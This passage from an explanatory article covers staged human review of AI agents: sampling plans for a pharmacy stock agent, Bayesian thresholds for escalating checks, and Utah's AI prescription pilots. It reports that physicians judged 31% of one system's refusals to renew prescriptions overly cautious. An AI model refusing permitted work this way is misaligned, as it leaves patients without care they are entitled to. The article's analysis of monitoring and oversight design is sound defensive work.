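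The plan also concentrates checking where it finds the most errors per dollar. At $0.50 per entry, finding one error costs about $167 when the error rate is 0.3% and $10 when it is 5%. But if the agent normally makes few errors, the plan protects poorly against a single serious one, because at an error rate of 0.3% an error has an 87% chance of getting through.

### Deciding how much to monitor

Anyone who samples regularly also has to decide how many errors justify more checking. Sponsors of clinical trials face this question when they choose which hospitals to visit. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring*, give the example of a sponsor that uses the share of patients who leave the trial early. It might send no monitor if the share is 10% or less, recommend a visit if it is above 10%, and require one if it is above 30%. They complain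 that existing guidance rarely explains the reasons for its thresholds.

The alternative is a Bayesian method, which combines new data with an earlier estimate of how likely each situation is. The sponsor states how many events it would expect at a low-risk site and at a high-risk site, and how common each kind of site is. The boundary is then the number of events that makes wrong classifications rarest.

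For the pharmacy, let *a* be the number of errors expected in a sample when the agent works normally, *b* the number expected when something has gone wrong, and *g* the estimated chance, before sampling, that it works normally. If errors occur independently, the method of Xie and colleagues gives a boundary of

(*b* − *a* + ln(*g*/(1 − *g*))) / ln(*b*/*a*).

Suppose staff check 1,000 entries a month and expect 3 errors in a normal month and 10 in a bad one. If both kinds of month are equally likely, the boundary is (10 − 3)/ln(10/3), or 5.8, so six errors would trigger full checking. If nine months in ten are normal, the boundary rises to 7.6 and the trigger to eight errors, because a high count is more likely to be bad luck when the process is usually reliable.

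A boundary of eight gives the wrong answer in only about 3% of months, but it misses 22% of the bad months because the method treats an unnecessary round of checks and a missed problem as equally serious. Weighting the two mistakes by their cost corrects this. If missing a bad month costs nine times as much as checking unnecessarily, the higher cost exactly cancels the lower probability of a bad month, and the boundary returns to 5.8.

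The boundary has to suit the sample size. With only 100 entries a month, the pharmacy would expect 0.3 errors in a normal month and 1 in a bad one. If normal and bad months are equally likely, the boundary is 0.6, so a single error would trigger full checking. That would happen in 26% of normal months, while 37% of bad months would produce no errors.

Xie and colleagues tested their boundaries in simulations and compared them with an existing method on real trial data. The tests show that the method can classify sites, but not that sponsors who use it end up with better data. The method also depends on good estimates of what normal and bad look like. A pharmacy with a new agent doesn't have these estimates and would have to begin with full checks to get them.

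### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is using staged checks for AI systems that prescribe medicines. The state has approved a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

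For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review a sample once a week.

Each change gives up some protection. In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription. In the second, a patient may already have used the wrong acne cream by the time the physician sees the mistake, though a day of it is unlikely to do much harm. In the third, most prescriptions get no review, so the weekly sample mainly measures how well the system works.

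A hundred cases are enough to reveal a system that often goes wrong, but they are weak evidence about rare mistakes. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none among the next 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none even among the 500. Finding none among all 600 patients would show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%.

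Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, but this figure doesn't show whether the other recommendations were harmful or just a matter of taste. If physicians disagree with 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be between about 1% and 10%. With 20 disagreements in 500, the range narrows to roughly 2.5% to 6%.

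For mild acne, this may be good enough, because *L* is small. KSL reports that Nolla is also exploring birth control, where overlooking a patient's risk of blood clots when prescribing could be very serious. Good results with acne creams would not be evidence about that risk, so a new kind of drug should start again at the first stage.

### What triggers the next stage

A patient count alone is a poor reason to loosen a check, because the system will reach it however badly it performs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilots, set a better condition for Legion, a company whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, the review covers a random sample each month.

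With 250 requests, the first condition allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have a 13% chance of passing by luck, but almost no chance of then passing the second condition. A system with a true rate of 1.5%, which is within the first condition's limit, would still fail it about one time in three. The larger second stage is therefore the main way to tell good systems from mediocre ones.

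These thresholds also assume that physicians agree with each other. Doctronic, another company, is piloting an AI system that renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for 250 patients in advance and for 1,000 more afterwards, then 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals in the first five months. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

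The 91% would fail Legion's condition by a wide margin, yet in most of the disputed cases the second physician agreed with the system. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so neither figure is a reliable error rate. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also asks companies to compare AI-physician disagreement with disagreement among physicians, and to publish the results that triggered each new stage.

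High agreement can also be misleading, because physicians may approve recommendations out of habit. Planting errors during the first stage would test for this, as long as the software keeps those errors from reaching patients.

### When a model update should restart full checks

An error rate measured on one version of a system may not apply to the next. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That might well improve the system, but the new version would approve cases that the old one sent to a physician, and it has no track record on those cases.

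*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires written approval, signed by all parties, for changes to the plan that Nolla submitted. A new version of the underlying model can change which prescriptions the system issues even when such a plan stays the same. An agreement that counts patients towards the next stage should therefore specify which updates reset the count.

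In the pharmacy, a new model, new instructions for the agent or a new tool for writing to the stock table should restart full checks, because each can introduce an error that repeats in every similar entry. A new wholesaler or a redesigned delivery note should restart them for the affected notes only. A sample with more errors than the boundary allows should also restart full checks, even if nobody knows of a change, because companies that host models sometimes update them without much notice. Correcting a typo in a report that the agent never reads should not restart any checks.

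Full checks by a pharmacist are expensive, so the pharmacy needs to know when to stop them. With *L* at $20, the checks prevent enough losses to cover their cost only if the error rate is above 3.1%. Below that, they are mainly useful for measuring the error rate. After 300 entries without an error, the rate is probably below 1%, and the pharmacy can go back to sampling for ordinary stock. Full checks continue throughout for drugs with a much higher *L*.

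The pharmacy can do much of this testing before it switches to the new model. It can keep a few thousand old delivery notes whose correct entries a person has already confirmed, run the new model on them without access to the live table, and use ordinary code to compare its entries with the confirmed ones. At 1 cent a note, 3,000 notes would cost $30, and finding no errors would put the error rate on such notes below 0.1%. The old notes won't show how the model handles an unfamiliar form or whether it sends a write twice after a timeout, so the first live entries still need a full check.

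The reviewer model also needs a new test after each update, because an update can change *s* and *f* while the agent's error rate stays the same. Mohammadi's reviewer caught noticeably fewer errors after an update to the software that ran it. If the false alarm rate of the pharmacy's reviewer rose from 3% to just over 4%, the reviewer would cost more than it saves even without the fixed rules, and nobody would notice from the stock table.
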